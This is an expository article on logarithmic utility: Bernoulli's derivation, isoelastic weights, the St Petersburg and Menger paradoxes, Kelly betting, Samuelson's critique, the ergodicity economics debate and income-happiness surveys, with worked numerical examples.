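# Logarithmic utility and the falling value of an extra dollar

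## The logarithmic model and what it says about an extra dollar

Logarithmic utility is a model of how much money matters to the person who has it. Economists use "utility" to mean a number that represents how well off a person is, or how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. In the logarithmic model, utility rises with the natural logarithm of the person's money, so each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before, and every doubling adds the same amount. The model appears in the theory of gambling and insurance, research on happiness, comparisons by charities and governments of gains to rich and poor people, and arguments about how much danger a society should accept for faster growth.

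If a person living on $500 a year and a person living on $50,000 each receive one more dollar, the poorer person has 0.2% more to live on and the richer person has 0.002% more. Economists call the utility that one more dollar adds its marginal utility. Few people doubt that it is larger at $500 than at $50,000, but it is hard to know how much larger. Under log utility, it is 100 times as large.

### From a ratio to a curve

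Write y for a person's yearly income and u(y) for the utility it brings. The model is

u(y) = ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm. To find the marginal utility, add a small sum h to the income and divide the gain in utility by h. That gives (ln(y + h) − ln y) / h, which equals ln(1 + h/y) / h. When h is tiny beside y, ln(1 + h/y) is almost exactly h/y, and the whole expression comes down to

u′(y) = 1/y.

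An extra dollar therefore adds 1/500, or 0.002, at an income of $500, and 1/50,000, or 0.00002, at an income of $50,000.

For larger changes, raising income from a to b adds ln b − ln a = ln(b/a) to utility. Doubling any income therefore adds ln 2, about 0.69. Raising an income from $500 to $1,000 adds as much utility as raising one from $50,000 to $100,000, but costs a hundredth as much. Since only ratios matter, income can be measured in dollars or rupees. Changing the currency adds the same constant to everyone's utility, and the constant cancels out in every comparison.

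Multiplying income by about 2.72 raises its natural logarithm by 1, an increase this literature calls a log unit. A 1% raise is worth roughly 0.01 log units at any income, so a hundred people who each get 1% more gain about one log unit between them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, has valued one log unit at $50,000 because it measured benefits against the value of a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000. Giving a 1% raise to a hundred people with incomes of $500 each also produces about one log unit, and costs $500 in total.

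In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1954) derived the logarithmic curve by supposing that a very small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what its owner already has, and then adding up such gains. To support this assumption, he compared a man who has a fortune of 100,000 ducats and an income of 5,000 with another who has the same numbers of half-ducats. He reasoned that a ducat means to the richer man what a half-ducat means to the poorer one, so a whole ducat brings the poorer man twice as much utility.

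The example assumes most of what it is meant to establish. Someone who thinks hardship makes money matter more than proportionately will deny that the half-ducat and the ducat are equivalent, and the example doesn't show that they are wrong. Bernoulli himself called the proportional rule a hypothesis, though a highly probable one.

### How sharply the curve bends

Economists usually treat the logarithm as one member of a family of curves, the isoelastic utility functions:

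u(y) = (y^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), with u(y) = ln y when η = 1.

The parameter η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by 1%. Marginal utility is y^(−η) throughout the family. At η = 0 it never falls, and a dollar is worth the same to everyone. At η = 0.5 utility grows with the square root of income. As η approaches 1, the utility function converges to the logarithm. The family is also called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, because a person with such a utility function is equally willing to take a given gamble over a tenth of their income whether they are rich or poor.

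Dividing one person's marginal utility by another's gives the weight formula, which compares a dollar at any income with a dollar at some reference income:

weight = (reference income / income)^η

With $50,000 as the reference, it produces these values for one extra dollar.

| Yearly income | η = 0.5 | η = 1 (log) | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| $5,000 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
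| $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $500,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the top row, each increase of 0.5 in η multiplies the answer by ten. The answer therefore depends heavily on a parameter that researchers know only roughly; most estimates fall between 1 and 2. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The value of money going to different groups* (2017) used the same formula to compare typical recipients of cash from the charity GiveDirectly, who had about $180 a year, with Americans at the median, whom it put at $21,000. By that formula, a dollar was 120 times as valuable to the recipients at η = 1 and 14,000 times at η = 2. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the piece, took the size of the second figure as some reason to doubt that η is as high as 2.

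The value of a doubling also depends on η, and it is equal for everyone only under logarithmic utility. At η = 2, a doubling is worth 100 times as much to the person on $500 as to the person on $50,000. At η = 0.5, it is worth a tenth as much. The common claim that every doubling counts the same therefore assumes a specific rate at which the value of money declines, and a person can accept declining marginal utility without accepting that claim.

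If someone is unsure about η and averages over the possible values, the result depends on whose dollar is the unit. Suppose η = 1 and η = 2 are equally likely. In units of the richer person's dollar, an extra dollar for someone at $500 is worth either 100 or 10,000, which averages 5,050. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher η, a tendency the Centre for Effective Altruism warned its readers about. In units of the poorer person's dollar, the richer person's dollar is worth either 1/100 or 1/10,000, which averages 0.00505, so the poorer person's dollar is only about 198 times as valuable. The two answers differ by a factor of about 25, even though the beliefs about η are the same. Working out each case separately, as Ord did with η = 1 and η = 2, avoids this problem.

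### Large gifts

The weights in the table hold for one more dollar but not for a thousand more, because each dollar makes the recipient richer, so the next adds less to their utility.

Suppose someone with an income of $500 receives $1,000. Their income triples to $1,500, and under log utility they gain ln 3, or about 1.10. Multiplying the gift by the marginal utility at $500 gives 1,000 × 1/500 = 2, nearly twice the true gain. This error is negligible for small gifts but becomes severe as the gift grows.

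| Gift to a person on $500 | Gain from the marginal rule | Actual gain under log utility |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| $50 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| $500 | 1 | 0.69 |
| $1,000 | 2 | 1.10 |
| $5,000 | 10 | 2.40 |

Giving $1,000 to a person on $50,000 adds ln(51,000/50,000), or 0.0198, to their utility. The same gift does about 55 times as much good for a person on $500, rather than the 100 times that the marginal rule would give. Splitting the money recovers most of the difference, since giving $100 to each of ten people on $500 adds 1.82 in total. The marginal rule overstates the benefit of large gifts by more when η is higher. At η = 2, it overstates the benefit of giving $1,000 to one person on $500 by a factor of three.

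The marginal rule understates large losses. If a person on $500 loses $400, their utility falls by ln 5, or 1.61, but the marginal rule gives a fall of 0.8. Using the simple weights to judge a policy with large gains and large losses for the same poor households will therefore overstate the gains and understate the losses.

### Wealth, income and consumption

So far "money" has meant yearly income, but Bernoulli's variable was everything a person possesses, and he counted the power to earn as the greater part of most people's possessions. He wrote that a beggar who takes in ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty ducats to give up begging for good. If the beggar would accept no less than a hundred, then by Bernoulli's measure the beggar's wealth is a hundred ducats.

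When everyone's wealth is the same multiple of their income, "one over wealth" and "one over income" give the same comparisons. This is true of Bernoulli's two men, who each have an income of a twentieth of their fortune, but not of a student and a pensioner. Suppose each has an income of $10,000 this year. The student has $4,500 in the bank, sixty years left to live, and total resources of $1.2 million, including future earnings. The pensioner has $450,000 in savings, fifteen years left to live, and total resources of $600,000, including the rest of the pension. Assume that both spread their resources evenly over their remaining years and that there is no interest.

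| What "money" means | Student | Pensioner | Student's dollar relative to pensioner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income this year | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| Savings | $4,500 | $450,000 | 100 |
| Savings plus future income | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | 0.5 |
| Consumption this year | $20,000 | $40,000 | 2 |

These four answers disagree even on whether a dollar does more for the student. A person who spreads wealth W over T years consumes W/T a year, and their utility over those years is T × ln(W/T). The marginal utility of another dollar of wealth is then T/W, which is one over yearly consumption, so the answer to trust is the one based on yearly consumption. "One over wealth" fails here because the student's larger fortune has to last four times as long. This problem doesn't arise for one person at a single moment, because T is fixed, but it does when we compare people at different stages of life.

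This result depends on the student being able to borrow. Without a loan, the student can spend only the $10,000 income plus the small savings, so the extra dollar is worth correspondingly more. Even then, consumption is the better guide because it reflects the hardship directly. The Centre for Effective Altruism also prefers consumption because it includes food that families grow for themselves, which matters in poor countries. Dan Acland, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, agrees in *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), published by the research centre Equitable Growth. He notes that a wealthy household can have a very low income in a given year and still live well. In practice, most people who apply the model use income because surveys record it more often. Acland at least adjusts it for taxes, benefits and the number of people who live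 on it.

The same reasoning applies to the $1,000 gift. The gain is 1.10 if the recipient spends it all in one year, but totals 1.82 if they spread it over ten years at $100 a year. Dividing a one-off payment by a yearly income therefore requires an assumption about how fast people spend.

### One curve, three uses

Economists use the curve to describe choices under risk, to describe how well off people are, and to compare one person's gain with another's. Because the algebra is the same in all three, it is easy to apply a number from one use to another without noticing.

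Ord, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The value of money going to different groups*, described a choice between a sure salary of $50,000 and an even chance of $25,000 or $100,000. The gamble averages $62,500, but someone with log utility is indifferent, because halving their salary would lose them as much utility as doubling it would gain. The $50,000 is their certainty equivalent, the sure sum they value exactly as much as the gamble. It would be $56,250 for a person with η = 0.5 and $40,000 for a person with η = 2. One can estimate η from people's answers to enough such questions.

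Researchers have disagreed about what such an estimate measures. Bernoulli thought people turn down fair gambles because the money they might win would do less for them than the money they might lose. Many decision theorists have held instead that the curve only summarises a person's choices among gambles. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) separate two functions. The first, f, gives the value of money when nothing is uncertain, and the second, g, captures the person's liking or dislike of risk itself. Choices among gambles depend on the combination g(f(y)), so two people can value money identically and still accept different bets.

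Alaoui and Penta show that, under their assumptions, g must be either a straight line or an exponential form, (1 − e^(−αx))/α, where α measures dislike of risk. If the value of money is exactly logarithmic, f(y) = ln y, the exponential form becomes (1 − y^(−α))/α, which is the isoelastic curve with η = 1 + α. A person with α = 1 will therefore choose among gambles as if η were 2. An observer who inferred the value of money from those choices would conclude that a dollar matters 10,000 times as much at $500 as at $50,000, when for this person the true figure is 100. The observer could not detect the mistake from monetary gambles alone. To separate the value of money from dislike of risk, Alaoui and Penta need a second good against which to measure the value of money.

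Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, likewise treats the utility that economists infer from risky choices as a hybrid of welfare and attitude to risk. The distinction matters in practice only if the two diverge, and evidence on related attitudes suggests they might. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality between people and inequality over time. The standard model of discounting uses a single η for all three, but the respondents' attitudes were only weakly correlated. A survey cannot settle what η ought to be, but this one weakens the case for estimating η in one domain and using it in another.

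If people's ratings of their lives rise linearly with the logarithm of income, that would support the logarithmic curve as a description of those ratings. It would not show that the same people gamble as if η were 1, or that moving from 4 to 5 on the scale is as large an improvement as moving from 7 to 8.

Comparing people requires the most additional assumptions. Multiplying one person's utility function by ten changes none of their choices, because the utility of every option rises in proportion. We therefore can't infer the scale of the function from their choices, but we need it to tell whose gain is larger. Saying that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to the person on $500 assumes that both people have the same curve on the same scale. Bernoulli admitted that one ducat means more to some people than many ducats do to others who are less rich, but said he was concerned with only one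 individual at different levels of wealth. He also mentioned a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom and will value them more than a poorer man would, but he set this case aside as a rare exception.

Economists have long disagreed about this step. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, Kenneth Arrow declared in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that one can meaningfully compare people's utilities and add them up. A modest defence of the common curve is that a government or charity that knows nothing about two strangers except their incomes has no reason to give either of them the larger scale. This justifies the comparison as a working assumption about groups, but gives much weaker support to a claim about any particular pair of people, the prisoner included.

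The choice of η can also include a moral view. Prioritarianism holds that a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, over and above the greater utility it brings. The Centre for Effective Altruism noted that one can build this view into the formula by raising η, for instance by 1. A weight of 10,000 at $500 could therefore come from a belief that money loses its value very fast, or from a belief in log utility together with a strong concern for the worse off, and a reader cannot tell which from the weight alone.

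### Near zero and without a ceiling

The logarithmic model works poorly at very low incomes. Each tenfold cut in income lowers utility by 2.30 units, so utility falls without limit as income approaches zero. A drop from $500 to $5 would lower utility by as much as a rise from $500 to $50,000 would increase it. At zero income, utility is undefined. Someone who maximised expected log utility would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving them with nothing, whatever the prize.

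Bernoulli's broad definition of wealth avoids this problem. If wealth includes food, clothing and the ability to earn, then everyone alive has some. A modern version applies the curve only to incomes above subsistence and assigns death a separate value. That value has to come from another source, since the logarithm ranks incomes for people who are alive and doesn't measure the value of being alive. Another solution is to add a small constant to income before taking the logarithm. With a constant of $100, the weight on an extra dollar falls from 100 to about 84 at an income of $500, and from 1,000 to 334 at $50, so the choice of constant matters most for the people with the largest weights.

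In his work for Equitable Growth, Acland handles the problem more bluntly by capping weights at 5 for the poor and 0.2 for the rich. The caps take effect at net incomes of about $14,000 and $140,000, adjusted for household size, and roughly 85% of American households fall between them. He concedes that the cut-offs are arbitrary, but defends them partly by arguing that researchers know little about the marginal utility of income outside that range. In the comparison between $500 and $50,000, the lower income is far below the $14,000 cut-off.

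Log utility rises without limit as income grows, though slowly. Going from $50,000 to $50 million adds 6.9, and going from there to $50 billion adds another 6.9. If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At η = 2, doubling income from $500 to $1,000 adds as much utility as all the income above $1,000 ever could, which is much harder to believe than anything the logarithm implies about billionaires. If η is below 1, utility has no ceiling, but it has a floor because utility at zero income is finite. The logarithm, where η = 1, is the only curve in the family with neither. Whether utility has a ceiling hardly matters for people choosing among ordinary salaries, but it matters a great deal in a gamble whose possible prizes have no upper limit.

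## Bernoulli's coin game and repeated betting

The St Petersburg game is the best-known gamble with unlimited prizes. Nicolas Bernoulli devised an early version in 1713, and his cousin Daniel made it famous. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The question is how much Paul's place in the game is worth.

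Mathematicians of the time valued a gamble by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. The first toss contributes 1/2 × 1, or half a ducat. The second contributes 1/4 × 2, also half a ducat, and every later toss adds the same amount. Since there is no last toss, the sum is infinite. Yet Nicolas Bernoulli remarked that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his place for twenty ducats.

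Daniel Bernoulli thought the old rule failed for much simpler gambles too. Suppose a very poor man gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The value of a gamble therefore depends on the holder's wealth.

### The logarithm applied to bets

Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility equal to its size divided by present wealth, so a fortune that grows from a to x adds ln(x/a) to utility. To value a gamble, he averaged the utility of each possible final fortune and then found the sure fortune with the same utility. For two equally likely outcomes, this sure fortune is the square root of their product. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin toss will end with 50 or 150. The equivalent sure fortune is √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so taking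 the bet is as bad as losing about 13 ducats. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet is as bad as losing about six.

In the coin game, a player who owns nothing has an expected utility of

(1/2) ln 1 + (1/4) ln 2 + (1/8) ln 4 + (1/16) ln 8 + … = ln 2 × (1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) = ln 2.

The game is therefore worth exactly two ducats to this player. Bernoulli also gave rounded values for larger fortunes.

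| Player's fortune (ducats) | Value of the game (ducats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 4 |
| 1,000 | about 6 |

Once a player's fortune is large, doubling it adds only about half a ducat to what the game is worth to them. A player would need a fortune of nearly 300 billion ducats for the game to be worth twenty.

Bernoulli then applied the rule to insurance. Caius, a merchant in St Petersburg, has bought goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they reach him. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500, so Caius thinks the price outrageous. Let x be the rest of his wealth. With insurance he is sure of x + 9,200. Without it, he has a 95% chance of x + 10,000 and a 5% chance of x, which under log utility is equivalent to a sure

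(x + 10,000)^0.95 × x^0.05.

The two are equal when x is about 5,043 rubles. Caius should insure only if he has less than that. By the same calculation, someone who sells the insurance should have at least 14,243 rubles. If the premium falls to 600 rubles, the thresholds rise to 20,478 for the buyer and 29,878 for the seller. Nobody, however rich, should sell this insurance alone for less than 500 rubles.

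These thresholds depend heavily on the curve. At η = 0.5, Caius should stop insuring once he has about 540 rubles, and at η = 2 he should keep insuring until he has about 15,300. One could estimate a merchant's η from whether he insures, and economists have similarly used real insurance choices to measure risk aversion.

Bernoulli also used the rule to explain why merchants should spread their risks. In his example, Sempronius has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten is lost. If he sends everything in one ship, the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him. Splitting them between two ships raises that to 7,033. More ships would raise it further, but never above the goods' average value of 7,200.

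### Cramer's square root

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had the main idea first. In a 1728 letter to Nicolas Bernoulli, which Daniel Bernoulli reproduced, Cramer argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. In one of his two versions, any sum above 2^24 ducats (about 17 million) is worth no more than 2^24 ducats. The first 24 tosses then contribute half a ducat each and all later tosses together contribute one ducat, so the game is worth 13 ducats.

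In Cramer's other proposal, the value of money grows with its square root, so 40 million ducats bring twice the satisfaction of 10 million. The average square root of the prizes is about 1.71, and squaring it gives a price of 2.9 ducats. Cramer thought this was closer than 13 ducats to what ordinary people would pay.

Square-root utility is the isoelastic curve with η = 0.5. For a player with no other wealth, the game is worth 2.9 ducats at η = 0.5, 2 at η = 1 and 1.5 at η = 2. All three values are finite, and nobody could choose between them by asking what a reasonable person would pay. The game is therefore evidence that marginal utility falls, but very weak evidence that it falls in inverse proportion to wealth.

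Bernoulli welcomed Cramer's theory as nearly the same as his own, which suggests that he cared more about the general principle than about the logarithm. He also warned against precise generalisations, because circumstances such as a prisoner's need to buy his freedom can change what money is worth to someone.

### Prizes that grow faster

In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that a logarithm removes the infinity only because the prizes grow no faster than they do. Suppose Peter pays e^(2^n) ducats when heads first comes on toss n. The first prizes are about 7, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million ducats. The logarithm of the nth prize is 2^n and its probability is 1/2^n, so each toss adds 1 to expected log utility:

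(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Prizes of 4^n make the expected utility infinite under Cramer's square root. The same construction works for any utility function that rises without limit, because for each toss n there is a prize whose utility is at least 2^n.

A ceiling on utility blocks the construction, since an average of utilities can't exceed the highest of them. Cramer's 17-million-ducat cap has this effect, and so does any isoelastic curve with η above 1. At η = 2, someone with 100 ducats would value Menger's game at about 58 ducats. But a ceiling also leads to odd choices. The same person would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing half their fortune, however large the prize for winning. Whether to accept such a ceiling also affects decisions about how much risk to take for the benefits of AI.

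Log utility has a matching problem with losses. If a game leaves the player with a fraction e^(−2^n) of their fortune when heads first comes up on toss n, its expected log utility is minus infinity. The player would therefore rather keep only a single ducat for certain than play, even though the game has a 50% chance of leaving 13.5% of the fortune. Curves with η above 1 have the same problem. Kenneth Arrow later concluded that utility must be bounded both above and below, which rules out every member of the isoelastic family.

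One reply is that nobody could honour Peter's promise. The French naturalist Buffon observed that if heads first appeared after the twenty-ninth toss, the prize would exceed all the wealth of France. If Peter can pay at most 2^40 ducats, about 1.1 trillion, the ordinary game has an average prize of only 21 ducats. Peter's limited wealth is a good reason not to pay much for a real ticket, but it doesn't explain what someone with unbounded utility should do if they believed the offer, and a theory of choice ought to cover that case.

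Buffon also proposed ignoring any event with a probability below 1 in 10,000. This excludes every toss after the thirteenth and makes the ordinary game worth 6.5 ducats. People do often neglect tiny probabilities, but the results of Buffon's rule depend on how the outcomes are divided. In a fair lottery with 20,000 tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below the cut-off, so the rule would ignore every ticket even though one must win.

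*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) attributes the standard conclusion to undetected errors in Menger's paper. Someone with log utility will offer only a finite price for Menger's game, because they will never risk ending with nothing, but that price can be very high. A player with 1,000 ducats would give up the entire fortune for a game that pays 55 ducats or less three times out of four. Menger's example remains a serious objection to log utility as a rule for choosing among all conceivable gambles, though it has little bearing on ordinary ones.

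### Betting over and over

Bernoulli's players each face one gamble. When the same person bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings, the logarithm appears for a different reason.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers get them. The teams are evenly matched, so every bet pays even money, but noise on the line makes some reports wrong. Suppose 60% are right.

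Staking everything each time gives the highest average fortune, which grows by 20% a bet and reaches about 83 million times the starting sum after 100 bets. But a single loss leaves the gambler broke, so all of that average comes from the case in which the gambler wins 100 times in a row, which has a chance of less than one in a billion trillion.

Now suppose the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current capital. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, capital has grown by a factor of

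(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Take the logarithm and divide by the number of bets. Over a long run the share of wins settles at 0.6, so the growth rate per bet approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, so the gambler should stake 20% of current capital each time. The growth rate is then about 0.0201, or 2% a bet, and capital doubles roughly every 34 bets.

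| Stake | Growth of average capital per bet | Long-run growth for one gambler |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

Raising the stake above 20% still increases average wealth, but it slows the growth that almost every gambler will eventually see. At 40%, almost every gambler slowly loses money in the long run, despite having a large advantage on each bet.

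The formula for g(f) is also the expected gain in log utility from a single bet, so a gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth will make the same choices as someone with log utility. The choices match because reinvestment multiplies gains and losses together, logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly wrote that the rule had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attached to money.

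He illustrated this with a gambler whose wife allows him a dollar a week to bet but won't let him reinvest his winnings. This man should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, as if η were 0. He may feel the same way about money as the first gambler and bet differently only because his winnings don't affect how much he can bet later.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing that fast growth is the wrong goal for most people. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), which first appeared in 1971, he accepted that a growth maximiser is virtually certain to end up richer than someone following a different rule, but denied that this makes the growth rule best. For isoelastic utility with any η other than 1, the growth rule is suboptimal over any number of bets and never becomes a good approximation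 to the best rule.

The 60% bet shows how large the gap can be. The best stake is 38% at η = 0.5, 20% at η = 1 and 10% at η = 2, and the number of bets makes no difference to these answers. Take someone with η = 2, whose utility is minus one over wealth. If they stake 20%, a win divides 1/wealth by 1.2 and a loss divides it by 0.8. On average, each bet multiplies it by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

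For someone with η = 2, a million bets at the growth-maximising stake are worth exactly as much as not playing, because their expected utility never changes. They would almost certainly become enormously rich, but the rare runs of losses would leave them so poor that the lost utility cancels the gains from all the other outcomes. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to doubt η = 2 for very large gambles, but the fact that the growth maximiser nearly always wins doesn't refute it.

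*Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), a reprint of Samuelson's 1979 essay, opens with the same concession that, over enough plays, the growth maximiser will very probably end up richer than a person who bets to suit their own taste for risk. Samuelson argued that such a person isn't aiming to end up richer than the growth maximiser.

It can also take many bets for one strategy to get ahead of another. In the 60% game, a gambler who stakes 20% has about a 70% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10% after 100 bets, and about a 94% chance after 1,000. According to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, it can take especially long for risky investments such as business ventures, though a moderate number of plays is enough when the risk is low.

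William Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, conceded that Samuelson was right about the theory but defended the rule as a practical tool for investors. He reported 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet returning an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. Starting from $1,000, the growth maximiser ended with a median of $17,269, with more than $100,000 in 166 runs and only $18 in the worst run. Halving every stake cut the median to $8,043 but raised the worst result to $145. Investors who use the rule often make these smaller bets, and for many investments halving the stake is close to what a person with η = 2 would choose. Ziemba's evidence supports the rule as a useful starting point but does not refute Samuelson's claim about personal taste.

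The growth rate is only one possible long-run criterion. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides average log growth by its variability and concludes that a gambler shouldn't take the 60% bet at all. Choosing between these criteria requires deciding how much variability matters, which is what a utility function was supposed to determine.

### Doing without utility

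The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues reverse Samuelson's argument by taking growth as the goal and treating utility as unnecessary. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) accuses economists of assuming ergodicity without checking for it. A quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over time for a single person. The velocity of gas molecules in a closed chamber can be ergodic, but wealth under repeated bets usually isn't.

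In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) describe a coin game in which heads raises a player's wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. Average wealth rises by 5% a toss, but one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, the average is about 131 times the starting sum, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has half a percent of the starting sum left. About 14% of players have more than they started with.

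*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), by Peters and Alexander Adamou, proposes that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. People should then act as if η = 0 when gains and losses are additive, and as if η = 1 when they are multiplicative. The value of η depends on a person's situation, not on how much they enjoy money. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters applied this idea to the coin game and reached a formula mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's. He argued that Bernoulli had found the growth rate without realising it. As evidence he cited Bernoulli's approval of Cramer's square root, which does not represent a growth rate.

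Meder and colleagues tested the theory by giving 18 people in Copenhagen about $155 each on two separate days. The participants first learned how each abstract image in a set changed their money, then made 312 choices between pairs of images. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied wealth. The most likely value of η was 0.15 when the changes were additive and 1.15 when they were multiplicative, close to the predicted 0 and 1. A cruder test, using only the gambles where linear and log utility implied different choices, supported the theory less well. Participants made the choice implied by log utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but split almost evenly on the additive day.

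In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that people under time pressure made more growth-maximising choices when each bet multiplied their wealth by some factor, but that time pressure had no effect when each bet added or subtracted a set amount.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, ran a larger test in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026). They registered their analysis in advance, showed participants their changing wealth after every choice, and paid them in proportion to their final wealth. Estimated η was higher for multiplying bets in all 58 people. The theory's fixed values of 0 and 1 also fitted better than a single η for each person. But personal differences remained, since people who were more cautious in one condition tended to be more cautious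 in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

### What the critics dispute

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumptions about time, including ergodicity, and applies to a person making a single choice. Peters had objected that averaging over outcomes means averaging over parallel universes. Doctor and colleagues answer that people imagine outcomes that never happen whenever they decide under uncertainty. The standard arguments for expected utility start from consistency among choices and don't require anyone to experience the average. The critics are right on this point, because although the coin example shows that maximising average money is a terrible policy for repeated bets, expected utility theory never required people to do that.

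Doctor and colleagues also argue against growth as a goal. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving them with a tiny fraction of a cent. The second multiplies it by ten each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance per round of reducing it to practically nothing, so they have more than a 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Nearly everyone would choose the second process, but the first has the higher average growth rate if the second's bad outcome is close enough to zero. Log utility ranks the two processes in the same order for the same reason, so the example counts equally against it.

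Their criticism of the experiment concerned a preliminary version of the Copenhagen study. They argued that participants may have been more wary of multiplying bets because these are harder to assess, and that the experimenters analysed each choice as if its outcome were paid at once, although participants cared about their final payment. Skjold and colleagues largely addressed the first problem by showing wealth throughout and checking that people learned the images equally well in both conditions. The second problem remains, because they also fitted a utility function to each choice separately. A person with one fixed utility function for the final payment may reasonably accept more risk on each bet when that payment is the sum of many small bets. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to compounding, but weaker evidence that they lack a stable utility function.

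Alexis Toda (2024), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard investment problem. If a risky asset returns μ on average with volatility σ and a safe one returns r, a person with isoelastic utility should put a share

(μ − r) / (ησ²)

of their wealth into the risky asset. The growth rule gives the same formula with η fixed at 1. With an extra return of 5 percentage points and a volatility of 20%, it tells everyone to borrow and invest 125% of their wealth. Someone with η = 2 would invest half as much.

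Toda also asks what the growth rule would recommend to a person who earns, spends and saves over a lifetime, and finds no answer. Doctor and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since people want money at particular times, such as while raising children, and not only a large sum at the end. This is a serious limitation, but the charge of pseudoscience goes too far, because an experiment could have contradicted the prediction that η will move from 0 to 1.

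### From one gambler to two people

In a letter of 1732, Nicolas Bernoulli told his cousin that he had no objection to the theory when a man values his own prospects. He thought the case was different for a third person who, like a judge, must value a player's prospects fairly.

The growth argument doesn't help someone judge how much good a dollar does for different people. Under that argument, a gambler with $500 and one with $50,000 should each stake 20% of their money, because both face the same odds and both reinvest. Each might value every dollar equally and still follow the rule. If the logarithm is used only because winnings compound, it isn't evidence that a dollar does 100 times as much good for the poorer gambler.

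Estimates of η from bets can mislead in a related way. If the Copenhagen estimates were used as weights, a dollar at $500 would be worth about twice as much as a dollar at $50,000 using the estimate from additive bets, and about 200 times as much using the estimate from multiplicative bets. The same people took part on both days, and it is hard to believe that the value of money to the poor changed between them.

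Bernoulli's own argument is more useful here because he meant the curve to describe how much money matters to its owner, but applying it to two people still requires assuming that they share a curve and a scale. Insurance doesn't require that assumption, because at a premium of 800 rubles, a merchant with 3,000 and an insurer with 20,000 both gain, each by his own measure. A tax that took 800 rubles from the insurer and gave them to the merchant would leave the insurer worse off, and we can't tell from how either man bets whether the merchant's gain is larger than the insurer's loss.

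## Surveys of income and happiness

Bets show how one person ranks their own prospects, while surveys can compare rich and poor people's answers to the same question about their lives. These surveys measure subjective well-being, which covers people's ratings of their lives as a whole and their reports of how they feel.

Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used Gallup polls of more than 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Each person rated their life on an imagined ladder from 0, the worst life they could have, to 10, the best. The average answer was about 5.5. Among people in the same country and year who were alike in age, sex, education, employment, marital status and health, those with twice the household income placed themselves about 0.3 points higher.

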